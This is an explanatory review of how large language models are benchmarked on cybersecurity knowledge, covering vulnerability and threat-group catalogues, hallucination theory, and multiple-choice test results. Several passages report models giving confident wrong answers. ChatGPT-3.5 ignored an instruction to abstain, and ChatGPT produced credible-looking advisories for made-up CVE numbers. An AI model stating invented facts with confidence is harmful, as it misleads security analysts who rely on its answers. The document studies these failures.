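# Testing Large Language Models on Cybersecurity Knowledge: Benchmarks, Factual Errors and Use in Security Operations

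## The catalogues, the tasks and the basic terms

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Security teams ask these models factual questions, such as what a given vulnerability does, how severe it is, or which group carried out an attack. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, to measure how often the models answer correctly.

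In *CTIBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) took a security company's report on APT41, a Chinese espionage group that also attacks for money, and replaced every mention of the group and its campaign with a placeholder. They then asked ChatGPT-4, a model several generations older than those now in use, who was responsible. It answered APT29, a Russian group, citing that group's activity since 2012 and its state-sponsored espionage. An analyst who accepted this answer would search the company's logs for APT29's known methods and warn management about Russian intelligence, and could miss traces of APT41 in the same logs.

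### Who needs these facts, and where they find them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems. Its software raises alerts, for example when someone logs in from an unusual country. An analyst then decides whether each alert is a false alarm and, if not, how far the intruder has got. Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) analysts collect and compare information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they use, so that the SOC knows what to look for.

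Much of the intelligence work consists of connecting information that different people recorded at different times. *CTIConnect*, a 2026 benchmark by Cheng, Liu and colleagues, gives the example of Magniber, a family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A 2017 article described it attacking users in South Korea, a 2021 CrowdStrike report described it entering computers through a flaw in Windows printing, and a March 2023 Google report described its operators bypassing SmartScreen, a Windows warning feature. Only someone who reads all three can see that Magniber was continuously active for six years and that its methods of entry changed.

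Analysts do not do this from memory. They consult reports from security companies, advisories from software makers, and a handful of public catalogues:

| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | One disclosed vulnerability in particular products | The CVE Program |
| NVD (National Vulnerability Database) | The same vulnerability, with severity, weakness type and affected versions | NIST, the US standards institute |
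| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A general type of mistake in software or hardware | MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation |
| CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) | A general way of attacking a weakness | MITRE |
| MITRE ATT&CK | A technique that real attackers have used | MITRE |

Cheng and colleagues report that these catalogues contain more than 200,000 CVE records, 900 weakness types and 500 attack patterns. The catalogues refer to one another, and many security benchmark questions test whether a model can match an entry in one to the corresponding entry in another.

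### One vulnerability through the catalogues

Cheng and colleagues illustrate such links with a chain of four entries: CVE-2024-21762, CWE-787, CAPEC-100 and T1203. The first link is correct, but the official entries do not support the other two.

The chain starts with a flaw in FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's network equipment. Fortinet published an advisory about it on 8 February 2024. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, locates the flaw in the SSL VPN, the function that lets staff connect from outside. The flaw's CVE number consists of a year and a serial number, so one has to look up or remember which flaw it refers to.

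According to NIST's *CVE-2024-21762 Detail*, an attacker can run unauthorised code by sending specially crafted requests. The affected versions of FortiOS range from 6.0.0 to 7.4.2, though not every version in that range is affected. NIST rates the severity 9.8 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns eight properties of a vulnerability into a number. This flaw's properties are close to the worst possible. The attacker can strike over the network, needs no account and no help from a user, and can do serious damage to the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system. Fortinet's score in the same record is also 9.8, but Tenable's article gives 9.6, so anyone marking a model's answer has to specify which source they treat as correct.

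On 9 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and set a deadline of 16 February for fixing it or taking the product out of use. The catalogue is meant to help organisations decide what to repair first. If a model described this flaw as minor, a team could lose the week it had to deal with it.

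The link from the vulnerability to its weakness type holds, though there is some room for argument. Fortinet assigned CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write", and NIST displays that assignment. In this type of weakness, a program writes outside a buffer, a stretch of memory it has set aside. MITRE's *CWE-787* gives the example of a list with room for three numbers into which the code puts four. In version 4.20 of the catalogue, from April 2026, MITRE allows analysts to use CWE-787 only after careful review, because people often misuse it and a narrower type may fit better, such as CWE-121 for overflows in the stack, a part of memory. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, in a public vulnerability database, gives a count of 17,025 vulnerabilities that refer to CWE-787. It also records that MITRE revised the entry again on 28 October 2026, for version 5.0.

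The next step links CWE-787 to CAPEC-100, "Overflow Buffers". This is a reasonable reading of the two descriptions, since MITRE's *CAPEC-100* concerns attackers who write past the boundaries of a buffer. But MITRE's entry for CWE-787 in version 4.20 of the weakness catalogue lists no CAPEC patterns.

The last step, to ATT&CK technique T1203, is the weakest. MITRE's page for CAPEC-100 refers to attack classifications from the web-security groups WASC and OWASP, but not to ATT&CK. The technique does not fit well either. MITRE's *Exploitation for Client Execution* (2018), the entry for T1203, covers flaws in programs that people run on their own machines, such as browsers, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader. A VPN service at the edge of a company's network is not one of these. However, MITRE's list of cases under T1203 is looser than its definition and includes attacks on VMware's vCenter servers.

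The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a research centre at MITRE that works with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, has mapped exploited vulnerabilities to ATT&CK. Its page for this flaw, *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities CVE-2024-21762*, lists T1190, "Exploit Public-Facing Application", as the way in. This is the better fit because *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application* expressly covers network equipment at the edge. The Center adds two techniques for what attackers did after the break-in, among them T1547.009, "Shortcut Modification", because they left behind a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) to keep read access to the device. An earlier version, *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities CVE-2024-21762 Mappings*, from February 2025, lists T1574, "Hijack Execution Flow", where the July version lists T1190.

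The chain is only an illustration in a figure. Cheng and colleagues took the benchmark's answers to questions of this type from official mappings, so a faulty link in the figure does not necessarily mean a faulty question. Still, the official entries do not support two of the links, which look right, even though the example involves only four special

 catalogues and one well-documented flaw.

### One group, several names

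Attackers rarely identify themselves, so the companies that track threat groups name them. Each company groups together the intrusions at its own customers that seem to have the same author, and names the group by its own scheme. Mandiant uses numbers, as in APT29 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"). CrowdStrike calls Russian state groups bears, as in Cozy Bear. Microsoft used to name groups after chemical elements, as in Nobelium. Cheng and colleagues treat all three as names for one Russian state-sponsored group.

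A search for one of a group's names can easily miss a report that uses another. For example, MITRE's entry for T1203 cites three reports in its line on APT29, but none of their titles contains that name. F-Secure's report is about "The Dukes", the one by British and American agencies is about "SVR cyber actors" (the SVR is Russia's foreign intelligence service), and Microsoft's is about "NOBELIUM".

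Aliases also complicate the marking of answers. When Alam and colleagues expected the name CHRYSENE and ChatGPT-4 answered OilRig, they counted the answer as correct because both names refer to the same Iranian group, although a simple comparison of the two words would have marked it wrong. But aliases are not perfect synonyms, since two companies may disagree about whether an intrusion belongs to a group. Alam and colleagues also found that published alias lists are incomplete and that an alias of one group is sometimes an alias of another. Their program therefore follows chains of aliases from the model's answer to the expected one, but it becomes less certain that the two names refer to the same group as the chain gets longer.

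### Memory, documents and invention

A language model stores what it retains from training in its parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. "The model's memory" is a convenient shorthand, although it contains no copy of the NVD for the model to consult. The training cutoff is the date at which a model's training data end, so a model with a cutoff in 2023 cannot have learned about a flaw that Fortinet disclosed in February 2024.

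A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. For example, a made-up weakness number has the same form as a real one, and the model may present both in equally confident wording. Factual reliability is how consistently a model's statements are true, including whether it withholds an answer when it lacks the information.

A model answers closed-book when it works from memory alone, and open-book when it also has reference documents supplied by a person or a search system. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on industrial control systems, tests both using vulnerabilities from 2024, after the training cutoffs of all seven models tested. In one set of 466 true-or-false questions, the models could read the CVE record. In another set they had no record, and the honest answer was that they could not tell.

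Many tests fall between these two conditions. Alam and colleagues, for instance, show a model the description of a vulnerability and ask for its weakness type, but do not show it the CWE catalogue, which an analyst would also have open.

### What makes a task knowledge-intensive

The phrase "knowledge-intensive task" comes from research on question answering. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues used it for tasks that people could not do well without an outside source of knowledge. They built a system that searched Wikipedia and passed the results to a language model before the model answered. Later that year, in *KILT*, Fabio Petroni, Aleksandra Piktus and colleagues combined eleven existing datasets, including some for fact checking and open-ended questions, and tied them all to a single snapshot of Wikipedia.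 Some of their scores credited a right answer only if the system had also found the page that supports it.

The security benchmarks often use the phrase "knowledge-intensive tasks" for tests that models take without documents, although in 2020 it described a need for documents. Alam and colleagues wanted such tasks to test memorisation, understanding, problem-solving and reasoning. Bhusal and colleagues argue that these tasks are a reliable way to gauge what models can do, and cite KoLA, a general test of world knowledge. Both benchmarks include questions that the model must answer from memory alone.

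The original definition suits security work better. Few analysts could name the weakness type of CVE-2024-21762 from memory, and it is acceptable for them to look it up in the NVD.

### Four kinds of failure

A wrong answer can come about in different ways, and the remedy depends on which it was.

A model produces a factual error when the information it has memorized is wrong. For example, a model given no document to consult might describe CVE-2024-21762 as a web browser flaw. Bhusal and colleagues test for such errors with multiple-choice questions about ATT&CK and CWE, without any accompanying text.

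A model misreads a document when it makes a mistake about a text it was given. For example, NIST's record lists FortiOS 7.4.2 as affected. If a model receives that record and still classifies a firewall running 7.4.2 as safe, better memory would not have prevented the mistake. The true-or-false questions with the CVE record attached test for such misreadings.

An inference can be wrong even when the facts and the reading are both correct, because the conclusion does not follow from them. Someone who goes from "the attacker can execute code" straight to T1203 has not checked whether the vulnerable software is a client program. To test reasoning, Bhusal and colleagues give models the technical details from CISA's advisories and ask for the risk assessment that CISA's specialists wrote.

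The remaining problem is failure to abstain. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as distinct from refusing a request because it looks dangerous. Bhusal and colleagues told ChatGPT-3.5 to reply "X" if it was not confident, then asked about vulnerabilities from 2024 that it could not have seen in training. It gave a confident answer anyway. A model that should have abstained may still answer correctly, since a blind guess at a true-or-false question is right half the time, and an ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge.

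Real answers often mix these. ChatGPT-4's choice of APT29 was mainly a wrong inference, since many groups spy for a state and were active in 2012. The date is also doubtful. For APT29, MITRE cites F-Secure's September 2015 report "The Dukes: 7 years of Russian cyberespionage", whose title puts the beginning around 2008. A document could have corrected the date but would not have stopped the model from treating a trait that many groups share as proof of identity.

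## Why rare, changing facts are hard for language models

A language model answering from memory is more likely to state a fact correctly if its training text repeated that fact many times. This makes it possible to predict, before running a benchmark, which security questions a model is likely to get wrong.

### How training stores a fact

During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters slightly at each word of the text so that the model becomes more likely to predict that word in that context. A single passage changes the parameters very little. If thousands of web pages say that Log4Shell is a flaw in the logging library Log4j, thousands of small adjustments push in the same direction. A flaw in an obscure plug-in may be described on only one page, and later adjustments for other text can partly undo that page's effect.

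A language model does not store each fact separately in its parameters. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) describe recall as a signal competing with noise. A network represents more concepts than it has independent dimensions, so the representations overlap, and other concepts interfere when the model retrieves one. Repetition strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less noise. Smith and colleagues say this account fits their data, but accept that others might fit too.

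### Counting how often a model saw a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant documents in its training text. They ran name-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of training text and, for each general-knowledge question, counted the documents that mention both the main name in the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand.

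The count of relevant documents is rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of them by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. People given the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. As a more direct test, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that repetition itself improves recall.

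They also estimated how many parameters BLOOM would need to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their analysis gives more than 10^18, while their introduction gives one quadrillion (10^15), but a model of either size was far too large to build at the time.

Later work confirms that size helps but gives a different explanation. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) covers 31 models and finds that recall of simple facts rises steadily with size. In the Pythia family, for example, it rises from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a model that gives a wrong answer lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the original passage up to the missing name and having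 it supply the name. They then checked whether it could use the fact by asking four questions without the passage. Two of these were in reverse, such as asking who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26–34%. When the models could work through intermediate text before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages, against 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

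The storage test required only one success, while the recall test required success on all four questions. This exaggerates the gap between storage and recall, but it does not explain the gap between rare and popular facts, which were tested the same way. A bigger reservation for security is that even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent compared with the record of a minor vulnerability. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of text, so with CVE records the models may lack the fact rather than fail to recall it.

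### A lower bound from facts seen once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, regardless of the model's design, the statistics of training lead to a certain rate of error on arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

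The argument runs as follows:

1. Training text contains only some of the true facts. A new document from the same source may therefore state a fact that the training text lacked.
2. The training text itself shows how likely this is. Take out one document at random and look for its fact in the rest. It will be missing exactly when the fact appeared only once. The share of documents whose fact appears once is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next document brings something new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
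3. Calibration here means that the model gives each group of statements about as much probability as the group has in real text. If 20% of new documents would state unseen facts, a calibrated model devotes about 20% of its output to statements it has not seen.
4. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

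For at least 99% of possible training sets, this gives:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Suppose that a million documents each state one arbitrary fact, that 200,000 of them state a fact found nowhere else, and that possible falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one. The last two terms then come to about 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would produce falsehoods in at least 19% of its statements, and a model with a miscalibration of five points in at least 14%.

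In this version, the model only generates statements and isn't asked questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions and to the answer "I don't know" by using the model to classify statements as true or false. The test is half true statements and half random falsehoods. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods.

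If the judge accepts a share *a* of the falsehoods, the model generates falsehoods with a probability of at least *a*, since each accepted one has a probability above 1/E. If the judge rejects a share *r* of the true statements, a calibrated model also puts about *r* of its output below the threshold. Most of that output is false, because there are too few true statements below the threshold to account for much of it. The model's error rate is therefore at least about *a* + *r*, twice the judge's error rate, so a model that cannot tell whether a statement is true will also generate false ones.

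For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate that again starts from the share of questions answered exactly once in training. In their birthday example, each person has 364 wrong dates. With 100 million training examples, a once-seen share of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. With one million examples, the correction for sample size is much larger, and the bound drops to about 8%. They also prove that a calibrated model can reach an error rate of roughly the once-seen share, so the bound is close to the best possible.

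A question whose only answer in the training text is "I don't know" does not count towards the once-seen share. If half the once-seen questions in the birthday example were like this, the share would fall to 10% and the floor to about 8%. A model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound entirely, but it is badly calibrated because that answer is rare in ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate text and have had no further training. Later training can teach a model to abstain, although most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

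The proofs assume that the training text has no errors and that the world does not change. Both assumptions make the model's task easier, so real error rates may well be higher. Kalai and Vempala also assume that each document states at most one fact and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. When this last assumption fails, error rates can be lower. For example, if Alexa Wilkins ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and guess correctly.

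Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data they controlled. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies, and a lower once-seen share again meant fewer hallucinations. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training made one model less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by about 40%, as the theory suggests. The four language models were small and old by current standards, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't give an error rate for today's systems.

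### Arbitrary facts and inferable facts

The link between a CVE number and a product is arbitrary, and nothing about the digits 21762 suggests a Fortinet firewall. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers and asked for the product, severity, weakness type and description. One evaluator compared the descriptions with the originals and judged 95 totally different. Yet 96 of the 100 generated advisories looked credible, as did 97 of the 100 that ChatGPT wrote for made-up numbers.

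ChatGPT did much better in the reverse test, returning the right number in 94 of 100 cases when given the text of a real advisory. An advisory names products, versions and effects, and its wording may closely match the text that accompanied the number in training, whereas a bare number provides almost no context. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models recall a fact best in a context like the one in which they learned it. A model may therefore have stored an arbitrary fact but fail to recall it when the question contains only the identifier.

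The theorem may not apply to most CVE numbers, because it covers only facts that appear once in the training text. A typical CVE record appears in the NVD, in the vendor's advisory and on the sites of scanner companies. Kalai and Vempala similarly see no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, since these usually appear in several places, and they suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of such errors. However, developers often remove duplicates from training text, which may reduce many copies to one. The evidence on repetition is therefore a better reason than the theorem to expect errors on CVE numbers.

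An inferable fact is one that a model can work out from the text it is given. If a description says that a program writes past the end of a buffer, a model can identify the weakness as an out-of-bounds write without having seen that vulnerability before. The label for this weakness, CWE-787, is arbitrary, but it appears in thousands of vulnerability records, so the model has had many chances to learn it.

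Severity scores also belong largely to this group. *From Description to Score* (2025) tested models on vulnerability descriptions without their CVE numbers and found that they scored less accurately when a description omitted important details. This suggests that the models inferred the scores, since a model that had memorised them would depend less on the details. However, the models may have seen some of the records in training.

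CVE descriptions often leave out what the official label depends on. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2024-0149, a flaw in an NVIDIA driver. The description mentions unauthorised access to files and limited disclosure of information, and the model predicted CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. The NVD lists CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, which the description never mentions. Unlike an NVD analyst, the model could not consult the original advisory, so it could have given the official label only from memory or by a lucky guess.

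### What security adds

Security facts are often rare, specialised and time-dependent. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) finds that larger models do better on average but still fail on these kinds of knowledge.

A model's training data lacks both vulnerabilities published after the cutoff and later changes to old entries, such as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's revised mapping of the FortiOS flaw. The model may have seen the old version of an entry many times and never the new one, which makes it more likely to give the outdated answer. It is also likely to recall facts from just before the cutoff poorly, because other sites had little time to copy them before the training data ended.

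Models also struggle because many entries are nearly identical. Cheng and colleagues point to CWE-787 and CWE-125, which differ in whether the program writes or reads out of bounds. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that models merge related facts even when all of their training text is true. These errors became more common as the imbalance between the frequent fact and the rare one grew. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports the same effect in models trained from scratch on synthetic data, where the researchers could set the frequencies exactly.

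Some questions are ambiguous about which CVE record they refer to. *HackerSignal* (2026) tests whether search software can find the CVE record that matches a description of an exploit. Some recurring errors come from generic descriptions that fit several records, and others from nicknames, such as Log4Shell, that do not appear in the NVD entry. A language model answering from memory faces the same ambiguities.

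Finally, sources disagree about some facts, such as the severity of the FortiOS flaw, which has published scores of 9.8 and 9.6. The proofs assume that training text contains only true statements, so they don't cover facts with two competing answers. If 9.8 appeared three times as often as 9.6 in the training text, a calibrated base model would answer 9.6 about a quarter of the time. A benchmark that follows the NVD would mark those answers wrong, even though 9.6 is also a published score.

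### A comparison with scholarly references

Academic references, like CVE records, are numerous, exact and easy to fake convincingly. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. Software then checked each reference's title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier against public indexes and gave the reference a score between 0 and 1.

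They summarise the results in one formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, so quality is near zero for small models on obscure topics, rises through a middle range and then levels off. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models of known size, and 74–94% within single model families.

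The dependence on size and repetition and the tendency to produce well-formed inventions both seem to be general. The raw error rates of the two fields are not comparable, because the models in the reference study could choose the ten publications they knew best, whereas Abdullah and colleagues picked the CVE numbers at random. The facts also differ, since the title and year of a published article rarely change and the title gives some clue to its subject. A CVE number gives no clue beyond the year, and the severity, weakness type and affected versions in its record may all change later.

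### Four predictions

These findings lead to four predictions about models that answer without documents.

Models are likely to do worse on identifiers than on concepts. For example, a model should be more reliable at explaining an out-of-bounds write than at identifying the vulnerability listed as CVE-2024-21762. Very common identifiers such as CWE-787 are likely to be an exception. Questions should also be easier when they include the text of a record than when they give only its number.

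Scores should also be lower on catalogues that change often than on stable ones. Comparing revised and unrevised entries within one catalogue would test the effect of change better than comparing CVE with CWE. The CVE list is also far larger, and most of its entries are rarer in training text, so lower scores on it would not prove that change is the cause.

Language models should make more errors on new facts than on old ones. Their accuracy should decline gradually for facts from the months before the training cutoff, then drop most sharply at the cutoff. Asking models with different cutoffs the same questions can show whether the newer questions are simply harder.

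If overshadowing explains models' errors in security, their wrong answers should tend to be similar to the right ones but more familiar. For example, if CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) is more common in the training text than CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read), models should mistake reads for writes more often than the reverse. ChatGPT-4's choice of APT29 over APT41 would fit this pattern if more had been written about APT29, but one case is weak evidence. If wrong answers were spread evenly across a catalogue, overshadowing would be a poor explanation.

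## Multiple-choice tests of security knowledge

Most multiple-choice tests require a model to answer from memory, and a program can mark thousands of answers by comparing letters. This makes them an easy way to check predictions about rare and changing facts. They are also among the oldest security benchmarks for language models.

SecEval and SecQA both appeared in 2023. Bhusal and colleagues describe SecEval as 2,000 questions on subjects from cryptography to web security, and SecQA as questions based on a single textbook. CyberMetric followed in 2024 with 10,000 questions. According to *RedSage* (2026), its sources include NIST publications, internet standards, books and research papers. SecBench, also from 2024, added short-answer questions and a Chinese version. Its creators report 47,910 questions, but *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026)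 found only 661 English multiple-choice questions in the public release.

Models soon had little room to improve on general security questions. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested 45 models on an 80-question version of CyberMetric. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 95.0% correctly and the much newer GPT-5 answered 97.5%, a difference of two questions.

### How researchers build a test

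Later tests draw more heavily on the catalogues that analysts use. Bhusal and colleagues built two of them for industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, water plants and factories. MAET covers ATT&CK and CWET covers CWE. They worked in four steps:

1. They chose authoritative pages: ATT&CK's entries on attacks against industrial systems and on countermeasures, and the weaknesses in a CWE list for such systems.
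2. They gave GPT-4o the address of each page and had it write up to five questions for novices and up to five for experts. Each question came with four options, the correct answer and an explanation.
3. Master's and doctoral students in computer security checked the questions. Where they disagreed with GPT-4o's answer, a more experienced annotator decided.
4. They removed questions that had several correct options or no answer in the source. This cost MAET 29 questions (2.9%) and CWET 36 (3.5%). They also corrected 13 questions in MAET.

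The two sets contain 2,036 questions in total.

Alam and colleagues used a similar method in 2024 for CTI-MCQ, the knowledge test in CTIBench. Besides ATT&CK, CWE and CAPEC, their sources included the EU's data protection law, technical standards for sharing threat information, and public quizzes. They instructed GPT-4o to write questions for professionals with three to five years of experience, and to give both the number and the name of any ATT&CK technique. They drew about 3,000 questions at random, checked them against the source pages and kept 2,500. Their breakdown lists 1,578 questions from MITRE, 750 from CWE, 40 collected by hand and 32 from standards. These add up to 2,400, so the origin of the other 100 is unclear.

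A year later, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) used models for part of the checking as well. GPT-5 wrote 3,879 questions with five options each. GPT-5 and Gemini Pro then answered all of them, and people inspected only the questions that at least one model got wrong. They removed 279 questions and corrected 126, and the final test is a sample of 3,000 of the remaining questions. This saves a lot of work, but people won't inspect a faulty question if both models choose the answer that GPT-5 originally marked as correct.

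### A question that six of seven models missed

One question in SECURE concerns the purpose of a "rogue master". In an industrial control system, a master is a computer that sends commands to devices such as valves and circuit breakers. An attacker who sets up a false master can send commands that the devices will obey. The four options are, in short:

- A: sending devices "legitimate control messages"
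- B: listening in on traffic inside the network
- C: encrypting that traffic
- D: dividing the network into separate segments

The benchmark counts A as the correct answer (the gold label). Of the seven models that Bhusal and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT-4 chose it. The researchers suggest that the word "legitimate" misled the others because it sounds harmless, while the attack is malicious. Here "legitimate" means that the devices accept the messages as valid, whether or not anyone authorised them.

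This explanation is a guess, but one could test it by replacing "legitimate" with "valid" and asking again. Option B is also a realistic use of a false master, since devices may send it their replies and impostors on ordinary computer networks often intercept messages. A model could therefore understand the attack fairly well and still get the question wrong.

Most models also missed a question about the main vulnerability exploited in CAPEC-477. Only ChatGPT-4 and Llama3-70B chose the correct answer, the mixing of signed and unsigned content. Bhusal and colleagues think the other models chose wrong options because those options name common types of vulnerability. The question was probably also hard because the bare number gives a model nothing to reason from, which fits the prediction that identifiers are harder than concepts.

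Such failures were uncommon. Scores on MAET ranged from 77.9% for Mistral-7B to 88.6% for ChatGPT-4, and on CWET from 80.1% for Mistral-7B to 90.4% for Llama3-70B. Bhusal and colleagues also gave some of the questions to seven doctoral students and seven security professionals, who averaged 77% on MAET and 78% on CWET. The models did as well as these people or better, although the people answered far fewer questions.

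The students averaged 77.3% across MAET, CWET and a set of questions about CVE records, and the professionals averaged 72.2%. With seven people in each group, this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, familiarity with written material may help more on these questions than experience on the job. GPT-4o's sorting of questions into novice and expert also may not reflect their difficulty, since the models did slightly better on the expert questions in CWET.

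### How far scores have risen

GPT-5 scored 92.0% on AthenaBench's knowledge test in 2025, 13.3 points higher than GPT-4's 78.7% on the same questions. GPT-4 scored 71.0% in 2024 on a different test, CTI-MCQ, so comparing that score with GPT-5's would overstate the gain as 21 points.

Later studies confirm that AthenaBench's test is easier. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models on both tests with the same setup, and Berriche and colleagues did the same with ten models.

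| Model | CTI-MCQ | AthenaBench knowledge test | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 78.7% | Alam and colleagues (2024 and 2025) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73.9% | 85.2% | Ovadia and colleagues |
| MiST-32B-DPO | 82.7% | 89.4% | Ovadia and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 91.0% | Berriche and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 92.8% | Berriche and colleagues |

Each of these models scored 6.7 to 12.5 points higher on AthenaBench's test, even though its questions have five options instead of four, which makes them harder to guess.

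Progress on CTI-MCQ has been slower than it appears from the headline figures. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are no longer the newest models, scored only 7.5 and 13.1 points higher, respectively, than GPT-4 had two years earlier. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty questions or to ATT&CK entries that have changed since 2024. Audits of the benchmarks have shown that the scoring method also affects the results, so small differences between studies mean little.

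Ovadia and colleagues trained MiST-32B-DPO on text that another model had generated from security sources, including ATT&CK, CWE and CAPEC, which the tests also draw on. They removed any training sample that shared thirteen consecutive words with a benchmark, but they acknowledge that this can miss paraphrases. The model's good result on CTI-MCQ shows that training on this material helps, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would answer questions from other sources.

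### Weaker results on ATT&CK than on CWE

In CTI-MCQ, models generally did better on questions about CWE than on questions about ATT&CK. ChatGPT-4 got 75.65% of the CWE questions right, which implies about 69% on the others. The same pattern appears in SECURE, where all seven models scored 1.0 to 4.1 points higher on CWET than on MAET. In 2026, Berriche and colleagues still found this pattern with GPT-5.4, which scored 95.0% on CWET and 93.1% on MAET.

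Alam and colleagues attribute the difference to MITRE revising ATT&CK more than it revises CWE, which fits the prediction that models do worse on catalogues that change often. But the ATT&CK questions also tend to be about rarer facts, such as which malware used which Windows function, and that rarity explains the result just as well.

Reasoning in writing before answering did not help the models much. When Alam and colleagues told them to do this, ChatGPT-4's score rose from 71.0% to 71.8%, while it generated about six times as much text. GPT-3.5 gained five points and Llama3-8B lost more than five. Alam and colleagues conclude that the questions mainly test memory. Calderon and colleagues found that intermediate text greatly improved recall in GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, so this result may not hold for newer models.

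### Errors that models share

All five models missed the same 293 questions in CTI-MCQ, about 12% of the test. If the models' errors had been independent, the expected number would have been only about 15. Many of the 293 concern countermeasures or the tools attackers use.

One multiple-choice question is about how the ransomware Clop avoids detection in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which analysts run suspicious programs. The answer marked correct is "Using the sleep command", which delays the malware until the analysis is over. Another option is "Calling NtDelayExecution", a Windows function that also makes a program pause. A model must have memorized the exact wording of a report to choose between them.

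At least one of the 293 questions seems to be faulty. The question is which tool can use PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, to discover email accounts. The answer marked correct is Magic Hound, but that is MITRE's name for an Iranian threat group. MailSniper, one of the options marked wrong, is a PowerShell tool for searching mailboxes. When every model misses a question, it is worth checking the question before concluding that the models lack the knowledge.

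Alam and colleagues compared the larger models in pairs and found that their errors also overlapped. The correlation was 0.52 between ChatGPT-4 and Gemini-1.5, 0.54 between Gemini-1.5 and Llama3-70B, and 0.55 between ChatGPT-4 and Llama3-70B. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 would mean that both miss exactly the same questions.

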